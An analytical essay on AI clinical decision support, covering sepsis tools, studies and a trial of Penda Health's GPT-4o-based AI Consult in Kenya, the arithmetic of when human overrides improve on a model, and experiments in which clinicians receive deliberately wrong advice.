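Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and delaying treatment by hours can be harmful. Most AI tools that hospitals use for sepsis estimate which patients have it or soon will. Treatment then follows a standard list. In the United States, the federal Medicare agency measures hospitals on a set of steps that includes blood cultures, early antibiotics and, for patients with low blood pressure or high lactate, a fixed volume of intravenous fluid.

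*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis et al., 2026) reviews AI tools for sepsis care. Sepsis Watch sends its output to a rapid-response nurse, who reviews the case and escalates it if necessary. Studies have associated it with faster antibiotics. Another programme, Telesepsis, combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations in five emergency departments. Completion of the full sepsis bundle rose from 68.4% of cases to 78.3% after the hospitals introduced it. How much of the gain came from the model is unknown, because the researchers only compared results before and after the change, and the hospitals added staff along with the software.

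Completing the bundle is also an imperfect sign of good treatment. Nguyen and colleagues report that the evidence for some of its steps is weak, and that critics think the fixed volume of fluid harms some patients. A physician who gives less fluid to a woman with heart failure may be treating her well, but her bundle will count as incomplete. A hospital that judges its software by bundle completion will count that physician's decision as an error.

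Researchers have also built models that recommend how much fluid to give a particular patient, or when to start drugs that raise blood pressure. These come closer to true treatment advice, but Nguyen and colleagues describe most of the evidence as retrospective. Such studies typically use old records to check whether patients did better when their treatment happened to match the model's recommendation. Because the sickest patients tend to get more aggressive treatment and also die more often, a model can look better or worse than it is. These studies also cannot show how physicians would respond to the advice, because no physician saw it.

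### A language model on request in Kenya

The most complete evidence on language models in real patient care comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus an internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a physician. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and researchers have studied it three times.

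In the first version, the clinician pressed a button during the visit. The model read the notes and returned several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and treatment, which the clinician could use or ignore. Between July and September 2024, clinicians pressed the button in 47% of 78,366 consultations.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these visits. In 62% of them, the model's advice led to no change in the notes. The reviewers considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of those the clinician followed it fully or partly. In 118 visits, the advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original plan. For instance, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman, and the model flagged that her blood results also suggested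 anaemia. But in 362 other visits, the clinician kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice.

Agweyu and colleagues calculated that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice. On its face, this is worse than choosing at random which advice to follow, because the clinicians seem to have favored the harmful advice.

A less worrying explanation for some of the gap between 58% and 22% is that clinicians may have been sticking to what they had already decided. When the researchers reviewed the cases with major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement. In most, the model had failed to flag a problem, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians follow such advice by leaving their plan unchanged, whereas following good advice about a risky plan requires them to change it, perhaps after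 they have explained it to the patient. If this explanation is right, the tool still failed as a check on those clinicians, but it did not lead them into a mistake.

Reviewers also could not tell whether a clinician who added a diagnosis after reading the advice had already intended to add it. To measure the tool's influence, researchers needed a comparison group without the tool.

### Traffic lights and coaching

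Penda redesigned the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The second version checks the notes whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs. A green tick means the model has found no problem. A yellow bell means the model has advice, which the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can still keep the original plan.

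*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025, with the main study period starting in March. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to an AI decision support tool. For the rest, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

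| Kind of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| **History-taking** | 32% | 11 |
| **Choice of tests** | 10% | 28 |
| **Diagnosis** | 16% | 18 |
| **Treatment** | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The improvement is worthwhile at this scale, but even with the tool, about half of patients left with a treatment plan the physicians considered wrong or poor.

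Two physicians on the panel who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. They did not know which group the visit came from, so their disagreement would tend to make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one. A more serious concern is that the panel judged care from the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the reduction in errors may reflect better record-keeping, especially in history-taking.

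Seeing the red alerts was not enough to get clinicians to heed them. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of some part of the visit still found a serious problem. At first, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda's managers then sent each clinician their own rate and their rank among colleagues, and arranged coaching from clinicians who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at about 40% in the other group.

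In the first month, before this campaign, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance. Penda was also fixing slow responses and badly tuned alerts that month, so coaching may not fully explain the later improvement.

The tool can't be credited with every problem that disappeared, because some were resolved as the clinician finished the notes. Among clinicians whose alerts were silent, so that they never saw one, 45% to 50% of visits started with a red result and about 40% ended with one.

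A low "left in red" rate is still a measure of agreement with the model, and Penda gave clinicians a social reason to agree. The model's warnings were informative in this case, as the physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where its last verdict on treatment was red, against 34% where it was green. But about a third of the treatment plans with a green tick therefore contained an error, and a clinician who takes the tick as approval can easily make an error of omission. These errors suggest that GPT-4o's performance was still at least partly a limiting factor, although OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) argued that model performance no longer was the limiting factor in tools like this.

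Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit from the tool. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Korom and colleagues also found that patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Patients who wanted an antibiotic may be content to receive one they didn't need, so a better decision can leave a patient less satisfied.

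Penda's safety reports included two deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The model, running silently, had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had recommended oxygen. The visit was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and the researchers could not tell whether the clinician saw the advice. They found no report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

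OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians on the panel. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much its involvement could have influenced the results, but an independent trial is still desirable.

### The 2026 trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, and the Gates Foundation funded it. Clinicians received no extra incentive to follow the tool's advice.

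The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

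The adjusted result favours the tool, but the raw one does not. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where more patients had clinicians with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which appears to be the adjusted figure. Readers could easily take it to mean that fewer patients in the group with the tool had a bad outcome, when slightly more did.

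Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was a large effect to expect from a tool that advises on coughs, fevers and rashes, most of which get better whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool during the earlier study, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

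Clinicians with the tool produced better notes, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians was more likely to rate these clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. Visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the earlier study clinicians with the tool had taken about three minutes longer. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 that the model cost to run, but the rate of correct antibiotic use did not change.

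Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told reporters about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. His heart rate was high, and a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home, though this is one clinician's memory of what she would have done. A trial that counts failures over 14 days might miss this kind of benefit, since an undetected heart defect may take much longer to cause harm.

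The same six physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which are more directly relevant to clinicians' judgement. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was clinically justified in only 284 cases.

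Even if the panel judged every refusal unjustified, 484 of the 716 unjustified responses must have come from clinicians who followed the advice at least in part. Most of the advice was sound, so the most likely problem is that these clinicians followed too little of it, perhaps by correcting the notes but not the prescription. On this evidence, under-reliance was the more common failure at Penda, though the physicians on the panel judged from records without seeing the patients.

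Penda's clinics are urban, private and unusually well equipped with software, so clinicians elsewhere may respond differently. The trial's researchers caution that the results need testing in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high (University of Birmingham, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes early-stage work on a similar tool for newborn care at two public facilities in Kenya.

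The 42 alerts with unsafe advice matter most for judging whether it is safe to leave the final decision to a person, but they are too few to show reliably how often clinicians catch a model's mistakes. As models improve, live care will produce even fewer such cases per thousand alerts, which is one reason researchers plant wrong advice in experiments.

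## When a human with the final say can improve on the model

An override helps when the model was wrong and does harm when it was right. For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers are enough to work out whether a person's overrides do more good than harm.

### The accuracy condition

Suppose an insurer's model recommends accepting or declining each applicant, and an underwriter makes the decision. Let p be the probability that the model's advice is right. Let a be the probability that the underwriter follows the advice when it is right, and b the probability that she follows it when it is wrong. An ideal underwriter would have a = 1 and b = 0.

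She can reach the right decision by following right advice, which happens with probability pa, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − b). Therefore:

joint accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If the insurer applied the model's advice without her, its accuracy would be p. She does better than that only if:

(1 − p)(1 − b) > p(1 − a)

The left side is the share of all cases in which she corrects the model, and the right side is the share in which she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. So she improves on the model only if more than half of her overrides are right.

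A hypothetical example shows how strict this condition is. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the underwriter catches 40% of its mistakes, so b is 0.6. In 1,000 applications, she corrects 40 of the model's 100 errors, a gain of four percentage points. But if she also rejects 40 of its 900 correct suggestions, or about 4.4%, she loses the whole gain. If the model is right 98% of the time and she catches the same share of its mistakes, she corrects eight of 20 errors, and rejecting just eight of the 980 correct suggestions, or about 0.8%, cancels the gain.

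So an underwriter can start to lower accuracy without changing how she reviews the model's advice. If she always catches 40% of wrong advice and rejects 3% of right advice, she raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with the first model and lowers it by 2.1 points with the second.

The limits are even tighter when there are more than two options. A physician who catches a wrong dose but picks the right replacement only half the time can reject only half as much right advice and still improve on the model.

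Complementarity also requires the pair to beat the unaided person. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that this requirement is redundant when the model is more accurate than the person and the person never changes an answer that both reached. The pair then beats both the model and the unaided person exactly when the person's overrides are right more than half the time.

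They also published counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a system's advice and then gave a final answer. Five of the seven systems were simulated. The table gives rates calculated from those counts. The "limit" is the share of correct advice the clinicians could have rejected before doing worse than the model alone.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Wrong advice caught | Right advice rejected | Limit | Final accuracy |
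|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knee MRI** | 80% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 77% |
| **Heart tracings (ECG)** | 70% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 66% |
| **Spinal X-rays** | 78% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% | 88% |
| **Bleeding risk, colonoscopy** | 83% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% | 78% |
| **Small-bowel lesions** | 81% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 80% |
| **Ulcerative colitis** | 80% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 84% |
| **Colorectal lesions** | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 80% |

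The radiologists reading knee scans caught two-thirds of the model's wrong advice but did worse than the model. The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions caught a much smaller share, yet they improved on their model by seven points because they rarely rejected correct advice.

In the four studies where clinicians fell short of the model, the model was also more accurate than the clinicians were on their own. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong model discourages people from correcting it. But I think the clinicians' main problem was stubbornness, because by the same researchers' counts, they kept their own wrong answer despite correct advice about six to 11 times as often as they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice. Making a diagnosis before seeing the advice may have encouraged this, since people can be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they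 have just made.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a fatal dose is much worse than a delayed one. Suppose dosing software recommends the right dose for 980 of 1,000 patients and a potentially fatal overdose for the other 20. A physician corrects eight of the overdoses, but she also delays 49 of the right doses (5%) by querying them. If a late dose counts as a wrong decision, accuracy falls from 98% to 93.9%. She has still reduced harm if an overdose is more than about six times as bad as a delay (49 ÷ 8).

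The general condition multiplies each side by what the mistake costs:

(1 − p)(1 − b) × cost of following wrong advice > p(1 − a) × cost of rejecting right advice

A physician's overrides can also increase harm even when they raise accuracy. This would probably happen if they prevented 30 needless delays but changed one safe dose to a fatal one.

A missed diagnosis can cost far more than a false alarm. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) cites malpractice payments averaging close to $1 million per litigated case of undiagnosed breast cancer, against about $1,200 in follow-up care for a false alarm. This ratio of over 800 to one overstates the difference for a typical patient, because many missed cancers never lead to a lawsuit.

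However, a hospital can allow for some errors being more harmful than others without relying on a human reviewer. It can lower the score at which the software recommends further tests, so that the software misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki calculate that a threshold chosen for accuracy can lead to up to four times the extreme losses of one chosen to limit them. The difference in harm is therefore a good reason to have a cautious human reviewer mainly when the software's designers ignored it. If the software's threshold is already cautious, a physician who adds her own caution may cause many delays and prevent few overdoses.

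### What a person can add

A person and a model gain nothing from working together if they are good at the same cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves this for a system whose average loss on each type of case is a weighted average of the person's and the model's. Such a system cannot outperform both of them if one always does better than the other, or if the person gives the model's advice the same weight every time.

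Suppose 80% of an insurer's applications are routine. The model is wrong on 5% of these and the underwriter on 10%. On the unusual 20%, the model is wrong 30% of the time and the underwriter 20%. Overall, the model is wrong on 10% of applications and the underwriter on 12%. If the final decision follows each half the time at random, the error rate is 11%, which is worse than the model's. But if the underwriter follows the model on routine applications and her own judgement on unusual ones, the error rate drops to 8%.

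A human may improve on the model in unusual cases, because the model has few similar cases to learn from. A human may also have soft information, meaning things they learn about a case that are not in the model's data. For example, an applicant may explain on the phone that she missed a year of check-ups because she was working abroad, or a physician may notice that a patient looks much sicker than his test results suggest.

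A third advantage is that a human can learn which mistakes the model repeats. For example, the model might raise the risk score of everyone who takes a certain heart drug, including people who take it for migraine. An underwriter who knows this can correct the scores of the migraine patients and leave the model's other advice alone. She then catches many errors while rejecting little good advice, which helps meet the accuracy condition. But once she can describe the pattern, the insurer can also fix the model.

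*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person's judgement can add much more to a model's suggestion when the two have different information. In one example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a physician and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's view is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83%. This assumes that they use separate evidence, such as the physician's bedside observations and the model's analysis of past records.

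People often treat overlapping sources of information as independent. An underwriter may count high blood pressure in the file and a high risk score as two reasons to raise the premium, although the score already includes the blood pressure. Amin and colleagues model a person who always makes this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. If she already has more than half of the information behind the model's advice, a weak model makes her decisions worse. A stronger one can help her, unless the overlap is very large. But as the model keeps improving, it eventually makes better decisions alone than she makes with its help.

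That last result assumes she never learns to use the advice properly. In the same framework, a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always improve on the model. Her advantage can still shrink if the model gains access to new kinds of data. For example, a language model can read the doctor's letter about migraine, which is unavailable to a model that reads only prescription codes.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

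Psychologists have compared expert judgement with formulas since well before modern AI. Paul Meehl set out the issue in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of using the same facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks them over informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns them into a prediction.

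The results have mostly favoured the formula. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour, found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and had no large advantage in the rest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

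A person who overrides a model whenever they disagree with it will be no more accurate than they would be without it. Suppose an underwriter is right 80% of the time on her own, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 yes-or-no decisions, they will disagree on about 26. She will be right in eight of these and the model in 18, so fewer than a third of her overrides will be correct. Her final accuracy will still be 80%.

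To improve on the model, an underwriter has to override it only when she has a particular reason to think it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues connect this to metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence matches their chance of being right. An underwriter who is equally confident in her good and bad judgements can't judge well when to override the model, however much she knows about insurance.

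The older research doesn't settle whether she can do this. Like the insulin trials, it tested experts and formulas separately, not experts correcting a formula's advice. It also focused on how experts and formulas combine a given set of facts, which excludes soft information. People may be better at gathering facts than at weighing them. If so, an underwriter who learns something important might do better to enter it into the model and accept the new score than to adjust the old score by feel.

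### The broken-leg case

Meehl allowed an exception. In his example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster knows that he has just broken his leg. The forecaster should ignore the formula. Researchers now use "broken leg" for any rare and decisive fact that a model leaves out.

A pathologist's report confirming cancer is a broken-leg case if it arrives after the model has calculated the applicant's risk score. So is a patient's severe allergy to the proposed drug if the hospital's record omits it. In both cases the model did not have the fact, the fact is easy to verify, and almost any expert would agree on what it means. An underwriter's feeling that an applicant sounded evasive does not meet this standard, even if it is sometimes right.

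The fact that broken legs occur does not by itself justify a general power to override. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, all because of broken legs. A physician spots eight of them but also imagines a broken leg in 2% of the other 990 cases, so she spoils about 20 right answers to correct eight wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues formally distinguish the condition that such cases sometimes occur from the much stronger condition that people recognise them more often than they invent them.

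This skill is also hard to learn because such cases are rare. A physician who has good reason to override the model only twice a year gets little practice at telling good reasons from mistaken ones, and she may never find out what would have happened if she had followed the model.

### Why people may check less as models improve

The calculations so far treat a and b as fixed, but a person may stop looking for mistakes once they become rare. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms can detect problems instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write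 down numbers without noticing what they are.

The half-hour limit may not apply directly to underwriters and physicians, who have to act on each case rather than watch a dial, though signing a recommendation can become as automatic as filling in a log.

Bainbridge's deeper objection was that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the two disagree, the operator has no good basis for deciding which is right. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. Her objection is strongest when the operator and the computer work from the same data, whereas a physician who can examine the patient has other evidence to use.

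She also argued that operators lose the skill they need to take over, because knowledge of a process develops through use and feedback. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but later generations would not have done so. She therefore thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the greatest investment in training.

Economists reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone gets bored or forgetful. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person can accept a model's advice or solve the case herself, which takes effort. She accepts the advice if the model's chance of being right is higher than her own chance minus this amount:

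cost of effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose the effort of judging a case herself counts as a loss of 1 unit, a correct decision earns her 10 units and a wrong one loses her 10. She will then make the effort only if it improves her accuracy by more than 1 ÷ 20, or five percentage points. She will follow a model that is right 90% of the time even if she would have been right 94% of the time on her own. She knows this and has decided that the extra four points are not worth the effort, so she isn't showing automation bias in the sense of overrating the advice.

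Checking also prevents fewer mistakes per hour as the model improves. If a check takes ten minutes and catches 40% of the model's mistakes, an underwriter reviewing a 90%-accurate model prevents one mistake in every 25 files, or about one every four hours. With a 98%-accurate model, preventing one mistake takes 125 files, or about 21 hours.

Paying people for accuracy becomes expensive for the same reason. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends work by Bastani and Cachon on workers who can simply submit a model's answer. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the model's error rate. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 2% makes this minimum five times as high. Under more elaborate schemes that base pay only on accuracy, the payment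 required still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

Yin and colleagues propose planting tasks with deliberately wrong advice and paying a bonus for catching it, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the model errs. Bainbridge had warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Which concern matters more probably depends on how many wrong suggestions an employer has to plant. The payment theory also fits data labelling better than medicine, where professional pride, licensing and the fear of harming a patient give people other reasons to check.

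Total performance can rise even when a person puts less effort into each project. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a worker who divides limited time among projects. If she judges the model's ability correctly, she spends less time on each project as the model improves, completes more projects, and total performance rises. If she overrates the model, she reduces her effort too much, and over some range a better model can lower total performance. If she underrates it, performance still improves, but more slowly.

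A person who understands the advice perfectly can still make worse decisions with it than without it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who updates her beliefs correctly after seeing advice and then decides how much more information to collect, at a cost. The advice can lead her to stop looking even when it is not accurate enough to make up for the information she would have found.

For example, suppose a physician doses correctly 95% of the time if she looks up the latest kidney test and 70% if she doesn't, so she always looks. Then the hospital installs software that is right 92% of the time. With the software, looking up the test raises her accuracy only from 92% to 97%, which may not seem worth the time on a busy ward. If she sensibly decides to save that time and rely on the software, her accuracy falls from the original 95% to 92%, and her patients get the wrong dose more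 often than before the software was installed.

Lost vigilance does not make joint accuracy lower than the model's, as bad overrides can. When a person approves everything, a and b are both 1, so joint accuracy is p. But she adds nothing, and her employer may be using a weaker model than it would otherwise accept because it believes that someone is checking.

### What researchers have to measure

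Researchers need to know a and b separately, and how serious each kind of mistake is, to tell whether human review is worthwhile. An agreement rate is not enough because it combines a and b. Penda's first study came close to separating them, but it could not distinguish clinicians who followed harmful advice from those who kept to their original plans.

Wrong advice is too rare in live care to measure b reliably, so researchers estimate it from controlled experiments, including those pooled in meta-analyses of human–AI combinations. But a clinician who sees wrong advice in every third case may stay more alert than one who sees it once a month, so an experimental estimate of b may be too low for a clinic whose model errs less often.

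## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

To measure how often clinicians catch a model's mistakes, researchers can give them correct advice for some patients and deliberately wrong advice for others, then count how often they follow the wrong advice. A good experiment also includes cases without advice, to show how many mistakes clinicians make unaided.

### Missing alerts and false alarms

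*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine hypothetical patients on a simulated hospital system. Only one prescription on each patient's list contained a dangerous error.

For three of the patients, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it correctly warned them about the dangerous prescription. For the remaining three, it failed to warn them about the dangerous prescription and falsely warned them about a safe drug. Half of the cases with alerts contained wrong advice. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and had told them to check every alert against a drug reference, which they could open from the prescribing screen.

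| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed the dangerous prescription** | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| **Left out a safe drug** | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The 78% are errors of omission and the 64% are errors of commission. But students without alerts also missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions, so the faulty software accounts for only the additional 29 percentage points. Part of that increase may have come from the false alarm, because a student who had just dealt with one warning may have felt that the safety check was done.

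Lyell and colleagues expected students to make more errors when they were busier. In some cases they interrupted students who were looking up a drug and had them calculate a dose. In others, the students had to prescribe eight drugs instead of three. Neither change had a clear effect on errors. Clinicians apparently don't have to be overloaded to show automation bias, although one interruption in a quiet experiment is much milder than a shift on a hospital ward.

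These rates also give a rough idea of how reliable alerts have to be. If students always reacted to alerts as they did here, however often the software was wrong, alerts would reduce missed dangers as long as they worked properly in more than about 41% of cases. But students would also leave out more safe drugs unless the alerts worked properly in more than about 96% of cases. Leaving out a safe drug for a day can be harmful if the drug is insulin, but rarely is if it is a cholesterol tablet.

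Most of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, and experienced doctors would probably miss fewer errors unaided. The results are most relevant to newly qualified doctors, who often enter the prescriptions when a patient is admitted.

### Choosing an antidepressant

Psychiatrists choosing an antidepressant usually have several reasonable options, so a recommendation is harder to call wrong. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked five specialists to rate 24 drugs for each of five hypothetical patients. A drug scored 1 if the specialists considered it among the best choices, 0.5 if fair and 0 if among the worst.

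The researchers then recruited 220 clinicians in the United States, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that appeared to come from a model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and four of the 12 were for a drug the specialists had rated 0.

Clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. The gain from right advice was small enough to be due to chance, but the loss from wrong advice was not. Right advice was twice as common as wrong advice, so the two effects almost cancelled out, and clinicians averaged 0.356 over all the cases with advice.

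The clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation. Ignoring good advice therefore lowered their score far more than following bad advice did, although the study is often cited as evidence of over-reliance.

When a wrong recommendation came with a short list of the patient features behind it, clinicians' average score fell to 0.262, the lowest in the experiment. When it came with a fuller explanation based on prescribing rules of thumb, the average was 0.327. The difference between these two scores could be due to chance, and neither explanation clearly protected clinicians from the wrong advice. The clinicians also didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse, because their average confidence was almost the same with right advice, wrong advice and no advice.

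If practising psychiatrists often disagree with the five specialists, the low score without advice may partly reflect a different opinion rather than worse treatment. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days and offered a $20 gift card as payment. One in five claimed to be "extremely familiar" with machine learning, a surprisingly high share for psychiatrists in 2019, and this group almost never chose the recommended drug. Some of them may not have answered carefully.

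### Doses in intensive care

Intensive care doctors treating sepsis must decide how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore included no deliberately wrong advice in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, and measured only how far advice changed the doses doctors chose.

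In one experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors set doses for patients from old hospital records. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, or a dose from an AI system, with or without an explanation. The AI's suggestion moved the average fluid dose by 90 ml per hour compared with no advice, and adding an explanation made little difference. Other doctors' doses moved it by 70 ml per hour, but this change was not statistically significant.

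This is weak evidence that doctors defer more to machines than to colleagues. The AI recommended different doses from the other doctors, and its advice was a single number while theirs appeared as a wide range. The two shifts, 90 and 70, are also close given how much they varied between patients.

Several of the same researchers later tested unsafe advice in a more realistic setting. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician examined six patients, chose the doses and then saw a recommendation. The researchers asked whether the physician would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation automatically. Two of the six recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

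Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count as catching the error. The nurse then tried to change their minds with scripted arguments, but persuaded only two physicians, both junior, to let an unsafe dose through.

Of these experiments, this one had the setting closest to real care and the most encouraging results for human final judgement. But the task was easier than real care. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, another paper on the same experiment, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings, so the errors were not subtle. The physicians had no time limit and chose their own dose before seeing the advice. They also knew that nobody had tested the system in live care, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop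 it.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At these rates, they would make more correct decisions than the system alone only if at least 26% of its advice was unsafe. If one recommendation in 20 was unsafe, they would stop between six and seven safe recommendations for each unsafe one they caught. This could still be worthwhile, because the dose a physician gives in place of a safe recommendation is usually safe too, while an extreme overdose can kill.

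### Accepting advice despite lower trust

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study that tested whether clinicians reject advice they distrust. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and a recommendation written by a language model, and either accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

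Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by an average of 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of them. They rejected 16% of the right ones, counting decisions they failed to record in time as rejections.

The averages don't show that the same person distrusted a recommendation and accepted it anyway. Some participants may have spotted the errors and rejected the advice, while others found it convincing. But a person with mild doubts and no better idea could easily have accepted the advice, especially as the only alternative was to reject it outright. On a ward, clinicians could also order another test or ask a colleague.

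The study also had no cases without advice, and nurses don't usually make these diagnoses alone. Nurses may have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they didn't know the right one, and not because they gave the software too much weight. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of automation bias, but a hospital that expects nurses to catch such errors should still worry about it.

After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points, but there is no sign that finding out about one mistake helped them catch the next. They accepted the first wrong recommendation 41% of the time and later ones 51% of the time. The cases differed, so this increase doesn't mean that participants got worse.

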